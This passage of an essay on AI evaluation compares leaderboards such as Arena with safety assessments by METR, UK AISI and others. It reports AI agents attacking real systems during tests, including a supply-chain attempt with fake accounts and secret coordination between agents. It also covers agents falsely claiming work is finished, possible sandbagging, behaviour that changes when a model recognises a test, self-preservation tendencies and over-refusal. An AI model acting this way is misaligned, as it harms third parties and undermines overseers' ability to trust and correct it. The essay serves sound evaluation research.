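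The next two models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, had skills of 3.10 and 2.86. GPT-5.5's 95% interval runs from 3.73 to 7.97, and GPT-5.2's from 2.07 to 4.57. Overlapping intervals like these are a reason to check further, but they don't always mean a tie. Murphy's analysis gives a 99.8% probability that GPT-5.5 is the better player, because the order would be wrong only if both models were at unlikely ends of their ranges. The probability that GPT-5.2 is better than GPT-5.3-Codex is only about 66%.

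Murphy also looked for favouritism in the final votes. Voters from a finalist's own provider were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support it than voters from other providers were (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). Murphy estimated the effect separately for four companies, and only OpenAI's, at 15.7 points, was clearly different from zero. Anthropic's was 3.7 points.

This matters for the ranking because a company with many models in the pool will more often have jurors that favor its models. Murphy accepts that the finding calls the scoring method into question, since the method assumes that a model's skill doesn't depend on which other models are playing. The bias could have helped OpenAI's models against other companies' models, but it is a poor explanation for GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2, because both come from OpenAI.

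The jurors could not see which company had made each finalist. One possible explanation is that they preferred speeches that resembled their own writing. If so, style again influenced the votes, but in a form no human voter would recognise. Arena (2026) reports that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Murphy published Agent Island's private messages, speeches and reasons for each vote, so readers can at least examine the problem. The published games had low stakes, and Murphy warns that models may behave differently when more depends on the outcome.

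### How Agent Arena scores recorded work

Agent Arena draws on the same public as Arena but gives each user one agent instead of two answers. The user assigns a task, such as building a website or analysing a file, and works with the agent until it is done. In one week around the launch, Arena recorded 160,480 such tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code. Angelopoulos says that Agent Arena "doesn't have a voting mechanism", although users can press a button to approve or disapprove of the work.

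The calculation starts with Arena randomly assigning a main model, which it calls the orchestrator, to each new session. Arena doesn't reveal the model's name, even afterwards, according to its guide (Arena, 2026). If users chose the model, those with the hardest jobs might pick the strongest models and make them look worse. Random assignment gives every model a similar mix of users and jobs, just as it gives each treatment in a medical trial a similar mix of patients.

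Software then scores the session record on several signals. Arena launched with five and has since changed most of them.

| Signal | What it measures | Change since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Whether the user's final button press approves the task | New name; formerly "confirmed success" |
| Praise vs complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaint | None announced |
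| Steerability | How well the agent satisfies a user who corrects it | Now covers turns that needed no correction |
| Bash reliability | How rarely the agent's typed commands fail through its own fault | Formerly measured how fast it recovered from a failure |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | No longer among the index's signals |

For each signal, Arena subtracts the average result of all models from one model's average result. The difference estimates how much better or worse a session goes because of that model. Arena normally weights every model equally in the overall average, however often the draw selected it. It also gives recent sessions more weight and calculates a 95% confidence interval.

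In an invented example, users approve 70% of model A's tasks, 60% of B's and 50% of C's. The average is 60%, so A scores +10, B scores 0 and C scores −10. If a fourth model enters with 80%, the average rises to 65% and A falls to +5, even though its approval rate is still 70%. Arena repeats this calculation for each of the four signals and averages the results with equal weight. A model that scores +10, +4, −2 and 0 would have a net improvement of +3.

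On the board for 13 August 2026, Arena (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 (High) a net improvement of 12.19% and GPT-5.6 Sol (xHigh) 10.86%. The revision of 18 November introduced the Agent Arena Index, with scores such as 1,487. Although these scores look like chess ratings, the formula that turns a rating gap into a chance of winning doesn't apply to them, because Agent Arena doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry model to votes.

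The coding index of 22 November had enough data to make luck a minor problem. It covered 69 models and more than a million sessions, an average of about 15,400 per model. If every session produced a verdict, a success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point.

The remaining problems lie in interpreting the signals. Users can approve only what they notice, and Arena's researchers found that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete, which they call "bluffing". A user who is fooled will press "approve", much as an Arena voter rewards a mistake that sounds right. Praise may depend on the agent's manner as well as its work, so style still affects the results, though probably less than in the text ranking.

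Missing verdicts can also distort the score. Suppose an agent satisfies 60 users and disappoints 40, and half of the disappointed users leave without giving a verdict. The recorded success rate is then 60 out of 80, or 75%, rather than 60%. The random draw doesn't correct this, because the agent's behaviour influences who gives a verdict. Arena may also switch models during a session if a response seems likely to fail, which makes it harder to attribute the outcome to one model.

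How Arena defines and scores failed commands can move a model up or down. Until 12 October 2026, Arena used fixed rules to decide whether a command had failed, and these sometimes counted a correct test or an empty search as an error. The old score also ignored sessions without failures, so models got no credit for flawless work. An AI judge now decides whether a command failed, and Arena reported that many models shifted as a result. The judge's preference for models like itself should matter less here than in comparing essays, since whether a command failed is mostly a question of fact.

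Equal weighting is another choice with large effects. Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) was level with several rivals in the text ranking but led Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) by 107 points. On task completion alone, it came second with 1,338, behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) with 1,346. Its overall lead over Sonnet must therefore come from praise, steerability and bash reliability. The typical task cost $33.11 with Fable 5.2 and $8.38 with Sonnet 5.5, so a buyer who mainly wants the job finished might sensibly choose Sonnet, which ranked third overall.

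## What a safety decision needs from an evaluation

Agent Arena can help a buyer choose between Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, because the buyer wants the better of the two. Someone deciding whether to release a new model must instead determine whether its risk of serious harm is below an acceptable limit.

A model's rank doesn't show whether its risk is within an acceptable limit. Suppose the limit is one serious failure in 10,000 sessions, and three models fail once in 200, 500 and 1,000 sessions respectively. The third model would lead a safety ranking, yet it fails ten times as often as the limit allows. If all three failed less than once in 50,000 sessions, even the model in last place would be acceptable. A model's rank can also change when a new competitor is added, even though its own risk stays the same.

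For a safety decision, someone has to set the limit on acceptable risk before seeing the results, or they could move it to fit. The evaluation must not underestimate the risk, which it will do if the testers fail to bring out the model's full ability, miss rare but severe failures, or test a different system from the one people will use. The evaluators also need enough access and independence to give others reason to believe the estimate. Finally, someone must have committed to act on the result, or it is of little use.

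### Thresholds and the people who act on them

A threshold is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, that triggers a stated action. Anthropic's safety policy has one for AI that speeds up AI research, since models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can check them.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from models it had by 15 July. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, examined one part of the report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed their early-warning threshold.

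Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The policy counts both expected and observed acceleration. Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. An early-warning threshold is meant to work before a dangerous model exists, so no leaderboard could have prompted that statement, because leaderboards rank only existing models.

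Fixing a threshold in advance constrains a company less if the company can later revise it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new versions of two thresholds, for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, among the policy changes since the previous report. A revision may be sensible if the old wording was hard to measure, but a company could also avoid ever crossing a threshold by revising it as its models approach it. Anthropic declared within three months of the report that it had met the research threshold, which counts against the suspicion that it was doing this.

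It is less clear what the company must then do. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that the third version of the policy dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He argues more broadly that a careful company can raise the whole industry's standards only while it is among the leaders, and that a company that stopped alone might lose that position. Even if Amodei is right, this flexibility means that outsiders who learn that a threshold has been met can no longer predict what will happen next.

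### Testing the full ability of the right system

A poor set-up is unfair to the developer on a leaderboard, but in a safety evaluation it makes the model look safer than it is. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness than with the other. If the puzzles had measured skill at breaking into computers, an official who saw only the lower score would have badly underestimated the danger.

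A very high score can also make an evaluation less useful for a safety decision. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not use the tasks to put an upper limit on the model's ability. Such a result counts as a success on a leaderboard, but people making a safety decision need to know how far the model's ability extends, and the test no longer shows this.

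METR therefore had to rely partly on other evidence, including information from Anthropic. METR had also seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success in open-ended research. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and said that a more confident answer would require more time, tests and information from the company.

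A model might also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Arena's method does not need to guard against sandbagging, because developers want their models to win there.

The tested system must also match the one that people will use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage. But one of the four was Claude Opus 4.5 Preview, a pre-release snapshot, so the finding applies to the released version only if the two behave alike. Meta's Llama 4 raised the same problem on Arena, where the result was a misleading advertisement.

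To find out what a model is able to do, testers often switch off its safeguards, but then they are no longer testing the finished product. A safety decision therefore needs both tests. A test without safeguards shows how much harm the model could do if someone removed or evaded them, and a test of the finished product shows how well the safeguards work.

### Rare failures and the UK test of July 2026

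The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had switched safeguards off in the testing that led to its most serious publicly known test failure of 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times across several models, with access to the open internet. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. In 10 of the runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

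Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* names OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the only other model involved. In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which hides harmful code in software that other people install. It submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

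The challenge was to retrieve a protected piece of data, so its ordinary score would record whether the agent succeeded. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly and left them without an apparent solution. Ranking models by that score might well have left them all tied on zero. The share of runs without unsanctioned actions would have been little more useful. Mythos 5 took no such action in 34 of 43 runs (79%), and that figure would be the same if the breaches in the other nine had all been trivial.

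The rate is weak evidence about ordinary use because AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive, the faulty task pushed agents towards drastic methods, and the testers had wrongly assumed that they didn't need to forbid deceiving people. But one attempted attack is enough to disprove the claim that a model would never do such a thing, which no number of clean runs can prove.

Runs without a failure only put an upper limit on how often that failure occurs. If a failure never appears in n independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. A failure that occurs on average once in 122 runs has about an 85% chance of not appearing in a 20-run test.

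Simulating a model's future use on a large scale helps, but even that can miss rare failures. According to the essay *the perilous state of frontier ai*, OpenAI's method for this can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A service that handled 100 million messages a day could produce up to 500 such failures daily that the method didn't predict.

Records of past use can also inform a safety decision. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic already knew of three when it found a fourth that its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents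 and no others of similar severity. Four in 481 million is not a failure rate, because about 98% of the transcripts showed no sign of the internet access that a break-in would require.

AISI also tried to learn why the attack in its own test had happened. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

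UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less in the replays but said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising the test, and that part would not carry over to real use. A ranking of attack rates would put the newer models ahead without showing this uncertainty.

AISI contained one severe incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later. In response, it has strengthened its monitoring and no longer provides internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

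### Access, independence and redaction

While assembling records to share with METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed, so arranging outside access was useful even before METR had read anything.

Outside evaluators often have limited access. METR (2026) had ten business days to run Claude Mythos 5.1 for a September assessment. Its main evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR was not paid. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version.

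In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

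Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank regulator, which a bank can't dismiss. But concluding that METR is no meaningful check goes too far. It can embarrass a company, even though it can't stop one. METR said publicly that Anthropic's July models might have crossed a threshold, which a captive reviewer wouldn't be expected to write.

Even a candid evaluator may be unable to show its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could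 and could not discuss.

The company's reason is plausible, and publishing a recipe for faster AI progress might be unsafe. But readers have to take the estimate largely on trust, more so than Arena's ratings, which outsiders can recalculate.

Developers' own evidence can also be faulty. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey about what its models could do. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also chose which evidence to present, much as companies choose the benchmarks in their announcements. METR could point out these faults because Anthropic had shown it additional material.

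### METR's judgement on misalignment

Anthropic's August report also covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

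Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

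A ranking would leave out most of this. For example, Jurkovic and colleagues judged the conclusion separately from the argument for it. METR had done the same in May, when it accepted the February report's conclusion about automated research but found the evidence inadequate. It accepted the conclusion partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had been public for some time and nobody had reported that it had automated a major field of research. People deciding whether to release a model don't have that hindsight.

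The reason for a safety judgement also indicates when to revisit it. If the risk is low because models can't do enough damage, each more capable model weakens the case, so a jump up the leaderboards is a reason to repeat the assessment. A stronger model might be just as safe if the risk were low because safeguards worked. Two models could have the same safety score, one because it can't do much damage and the other because its safeguards work.

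Anthropic set out its case as a series of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that monitoring would probably stop some kinds of harm. A reviewer can accept one claim and doubt another, whereas an average score would hide the weak claim. The report also covered an unreleased model that Anthropic used internally, which Arena could not have ranked.

The October review itself meets some of the six requirements better than others.

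| Requirement | What the October review offered |
|---|---|
| Threshold fixed in advance | A verdict on a stated level of risk ("low"), not on a place among rivals |
| Full ability | No new tests of the models |
| Rare, severe failures | Doubt that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk |
| Matching system | Models in actual use at Anthropic, including an unreleased one |
| Access and independence | Anthropic's internal report only; Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
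| Commitment to act | No power for METR to require anything |

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and expect better terms in future. It would be a weak basis for a release decision, but it is more useful than a leaderboard rank because the person deciding can see from it what is missing.

### A safety chart with a large audience

Safety evaluations also attract public attention. METR's best-known work is a chart of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported in February that the whole tech world could seem to be "hanging on the latest update to one graph". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople endlessly sharing screenshots of the chart, often to suggest that AI will soon replace much office work.

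METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes half the time. To find it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

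P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the rating formula rewritten with a task in place of the opponent. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its two-hour 50% horizon.

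From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled closer to every four months. By early 2026 the models were becoming too capable for the tasks to measure well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom. That is over three and a half doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the faster pace.

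METR has been open about these problems. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had cut recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a 20 November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), says in its full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

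METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones when it updated its time horizon plot, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on some capabilities was still exponential, but models did worse on work that needed judgement. Models designed evaluations that METR's staff did not find useful in any case, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who helped create the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, welcomed the broader tests and said much more work was needed.

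The chart's basic unit, the time horizon, measures tasks by how long they take people. Many readers misunderstand this, and METR (2026) stresses that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work alone, since models usually finish tasks much faster than people. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do anyone's job for a day, because METR's human testers come to each task without background knowledge, as a new contractor would. The tasks also have clear goals that software can check, and models do worse on messier work.

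An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including the attempts that failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make individual horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single point on it, including the newest point, which makes the headlines.

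Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on the chart.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's time-horizon chart with companies' own data on real tasks. At 80% success, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a strong warning against extrapolation, but it is not an error in METR's own measurements, because the forecasts converted other benchmark scores into time horizons.

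The 50% mark is also a poor threshold for most safety decisions. An attacker who succeeds in only 5% of attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. An operator who lets an agent run a power station would want it to fail far less than 1% of the time. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

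METR treats the chart as one source among several. Its June summary on Mythos 5 gave no time horizon at all.

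## Public rankings of safety and alignment

Between July and December 2026, at least four organisations published safety rankings of AI models or the companies behind them. Some measure how often a model misleads users or agrees to a harmful request, and others grade a company's policies. Supporters argue that a visible score lets buyers choose a safer product and gives companies a reason to improve.

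In *The missing column*, the blogger fargento asks developers to include an easily understood alignment score in every model announcement, because companies would then start competing on it. Most announcements lack such a score, since none of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues recorded addressed safety.

fargento thinks that even a bad first benchmark would help, because it would prompt someone to build a better one. That may be true, but a bad safety test has a cost that a bad coding test usually doesn't. A buyer misled by a coding score gets a worse programmer, while a buyer misled by a safety score may trust a model with work it should not be doing.

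### False claims of success in Arena's Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026, Arena published its Alignment Index, which ranks 27 models on three kinds of misconduct in about 90,000 agent sessions. One kind is claiming that unfinished work is done. Such claims appeared in about 10% of all sessions and in 48% of sessions where the user wanted a bug fixed.

An AI judge applies a written rubric to the record of a session, and people review its work. The rubric's wording can change the result a great deal. Another group of researchers used a similar method in 2026 to look for "overselling" in 8,600 real coding sessions. In one borderline case, an agent added a link to a website's menu and listed it under "Verified working". The agent had good reason to expect the link to be there, but it had never seen the menu, which was behind a login. Under the rubric, this was overselling, though not a severe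 case.

The researchers classed a case as severe only if its consequences were serious or the agent's conduct was blatant. In one such case, an agent asked a user sixteen questions through a broken tool, received only empty replies, and then listed decisions it claimed the user had made. The researchers found severe overselling in 1.8% of the sessions from a public dataset. This figure excludes milder cases, so the gap between it and Arena's 10% is little evidence that the agents in one study were more honest than those in the other.

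AI judges can also agree with people on how well a model behaved but disagree on what it did wrong. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, had Claude Opus 4.5 and groups of five people score the same 50 conversations from one to five for how well a model had behaved. The scores agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.84. The judge and the people also marked which specific faults had occurred, but they rarely agreed on these, with an overlap of 0.11 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This disagreement may not affect a ranking, which uses only the scores, but it matters to a developer who wants to know what to fix.

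Such a ranking can mislead if the models did different work. Program repair made up 8.9% of the tasks in a week of data that Arena published in June. If the share in the index was similar, false claims appeared in about 6% of the other sessions. Suppose two equally honest models each make false claims in 48% of repair sessions and 6% of all others. If repairs are 30% of the first model's work and 5% of the second's, their overall rates will be 18.6% and 8.1%. The first would look more than twice as dishonest only because people gave it harder tasks.

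The study of the 8,600 sessions warns readers not to compare models, because each model had worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Arena's agent service assigns models to sessions at random, a method Arena described in June, before the index existed. If the index uses sessions from this service, as seems likely, its comparisons between models are much sounder than the study's would have been.

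The sample is also large enough to compare the models overall. With about 3,300 sessions per model, a rate of 10% has a margin of error of about one percentage point. For repairs alone, each model would have only about 300 sessions, and a rate of 48% would have a margin of nearly six points.

### Why OpenAI's models could come first

OpenAI's models took the first five places in the index, although OpenAI had disclosed some of the year's most serious incidents. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been secretly cooperating before the attack.

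The index covers models working on ordinary users' own tasks, while the agents in the attack were running inside OpenAI during an evaluation. A model can be honest about whether it has fixed a web page and still take drastic action when it faces a hard cybersecurity problem and has a way onto the internet.

A rate of misconduct also gives little information about rare events. If a model did something drastic on average once in 10,000 sessions, there would be a 72% chance of seeing no such case in its 3,300 sessions. If one did appear and all misconduct counted equally, it would raise the model's rate by 0.03 percentage points, the same as a false claim about a trivial bug.

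A firm can reasonably give the index some weight when choosing an agent for routine programming. If the firm plans to leave agents unattended with internet access, it can learn more from the attack on Hugging Face, even though that was a single episode.

### Safetywashing

A model can also make few false claims because it rarely fails. Suppose model A completes 95% of its tasks and claims success in half of its failures, while model B completes 80% and claims success in a quarter of its failures. False claims appear in 2.5% of A's sessions and 5% of B's, so A ranks higher, although it is twice as likely to mislead a user when it fails. The high rate of false claims on repairs may likewise reflect frequent failure, since bugs are often hard to fix. Arena could separate skill from honesty by reporting the share of failed tasks that each agent presented as finished.

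In 2024 Ren and colleagues described a general form of this problem. According to Petrova and Burden's summary, they found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose and fell with models' general capabilities. They called the result "safetywashing", because a developer could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. One of their examples was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model repeats falsehoods. A model that knows more tends to do better on it, even if nobody has worked on its honesty.

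Users still benefit when a model gives fewer false answers, whatever the cause. But a safety score's correlation with capability is a problem for people who use the score to judge whether safety is keeping pace. A more capable model can also do more damage, so a safety score that rises automatically with capability may reassure people while the risk is growing.

The finding never applied to every safety test. More capable models did worse on MACHIAVELLI, which measures unethical and power-seeking behaviour in text-based games. Later work has found other exceptions. Petrova and Burden cite MASK, a newer benchmark on which honesty did not correlate with general capability.

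Their own ranking covers 24 models and 904 scenarios in which behaving well has a downside, such as disappointing a user. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed the most scenarios (90.0%) and Mistral Large 3 the fewest (42.8%). Size alone can't explain the order, because Mistral Large 3 ranked below the smaller Mistral Medium 3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2.

Models that did well on one kind of behaviour in these scenarios tended to do well on others, which Petrova and Burden attribute to a general alignment factor. But the scores could also correlate because some models are better at working out which responses the test scores highly. To rule that out, researchers would have to check whether the factor still predicts good behaviour among models of equal capability. Self-preservation was an important exception to the pattern, since models that scored higher on it tended to score lower on alignment in general.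 An average over all the behaviours would therefore hide a difference that matters for safety.

### How often models agree to harmful requests

Arena published a second safety ranking on 3 December 2026, this time of 15 open-weight models. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉*, an article on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (2026), describes the method. From 180,000 real conversations, Arena picked 735 requests that a model ought to refuse. These requests concerned cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Each model ran every request five times as an agent, without an internet connection or access to real accounts. Other AI models then judged whether it had actually helped.

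On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate, 3.6%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 8.4%. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash had the highest, 44.2%. These differences are too large to be due to chance. Even if the five runs of each request always ended the same way, leaving only 735 independent results per model, the gap between the two lowest rates would be well outside the margin of error.

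The average rises to 28.8% over five attempts. This is almost certainly the share of requests with which a model complied in at least one of five separate runs, since 凤凰网科技 explains MiniMax's five-attempt figure of 68.3% as about two-thirds of the requests. The site also describes the five attempts as asking the same thing five times in a row, which could suggest a user who keeps pressing until the model gives in, but the test had no human follow-up.

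If M3.1 Flash had the same 44.2% chance of complying every time, it would have complied at least once in five attempts with about 95% of the requests (1 − 0.558^5). The actual figure was 68.3%, so the model fairly consistently refused some requests and accepted others. The accepted requests probably have something in common that a developer can address. Many may involve fraud, since the 15 models complied with 18.9% of requests for fraud, compared with 11.6% of those for cyberattacks.

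In 29.5% of the recorded cases, the model used a tool before eventually refusing, a detail the ranking omits. On a computer with access to real accounts, that first action might have done some harm. Models that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% when they began by writing a reply. This doesn't prove that making a model write first would make it safer, because a model that is going to comply has more reason to use a tool.

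A model that refused everything would come first in a ranking based only on how rarely models comply with harmful requests. Such a ranking would also reward incompetence, since a model that tried to commit fraud and failed would count as not having helped. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) addresses over-refusal with a Safety Index. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests it answers, and gives refusals more weight.

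For the first version of its Safety Index, Artificial Analysis chose harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. This makes the scores easier to defend but narrows what they cover. A buyer who saw only the name might assume that a high score also meant a model was unlikely to manipulate people.

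For the index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, including any filters the developers have added, but runs open-weight models on its own computers without such filters. It does this because a determined attacker would encounter the models in these forms. The choice is sensible for judging misuse, but the filters may account for part of the gap between open and closed models. A hospital that runs an open-weight model with its own filters would get more protection than the model's score suggests.

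Other tests have produced similar results. In *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Whitehead (2026) reports that open-weight models did worst when acting as agents. In Petrova and Burden's study, closed models scored 0.65 points higher than open ones on a five-point scale. Arena's December ranking can't add to this evidence because Arena has not yet tested closed models in the same way.

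The research group FAR.AI ranks safeguards by what it would cost an attacker to reliably bypass them and get help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the group reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its tests, but that it bypassed the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Unlike a rank, a cost in dollars is meaningful without comparing models, and officials can weigh it against what a likely attacker could afford.

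FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards, which gives its ranking something close to a pass mark. At least one developer already uses each defence in the standard, so companies can't call the standard impractical. But it reflects only what companies can do now, and even the best current practice may not be enough.

### A contest that produced a benchmark

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before malicious attackers do. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the UK's AISI and the security company Gray Swan held a public red-teaming contest. Participants tried to make 22 anonymous AI agents break their rules in any of 44 ways, such as revealing confidential information or taking a forbidden action. According to Gray Swan (2025), 161 people shared $171,800 in prizes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors, and AISI staff decided appeals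 against the automated judging.

About 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) succeeded. The organisers ranked the models by attack success rate. The last two columns of the table show what each rate would mean for an attacker who keeps trying, if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success.

| Model | Successful attempts | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
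|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking), ranked 1st | 1.47% | 14% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, ranked 4th | 2.41% | 22% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ranked 22nd | 6.49% | 49% | 99.9% |

The first-place model does much better than the last-place model against an attacker who makes ten attempts, but neither is safe from one who makes a hundred. *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, the contest's research paper by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports a similar result from the actual attacks. Nearly all the agents broke their rules for most of the 44 behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts.

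Success rates from a contest also depend on how participants compete. They won prizes for the number of different failures they found and for being the first to find one, so they had more reason to keep working on a model that was hard to break than to repeat a success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) received 110,089 attempts and Llama 3.1 405B received 57,382. OpenAI's o3 was added near the end and received 13,958, which left participants less time to learn its weaknesses. Its rate of 2.50% may therefore not be comparable with the other models' rates.

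Zou and colleagues removed this problem by selecting some of the most effective attacks and running them on 19 models. The resulting benchmark, ART, uses the same attacks on every model, regardless of what participants found interesting during the contest. They found only a limited correlation between resistance to attack and a model's size or capability, so ART is much less open to the charge of safetywashing than a test like TruthfulQA.

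Public participation and prize money helped here because the organisers paid people to find faults. Contestants gained when a model looked bad, whereas a company on Arena gains when its model looks good. Shieber complained that the Loebner Prize rewarded tricks. This contest did too, but in security research a trick that works counts as a finding because a real attacker could use it.

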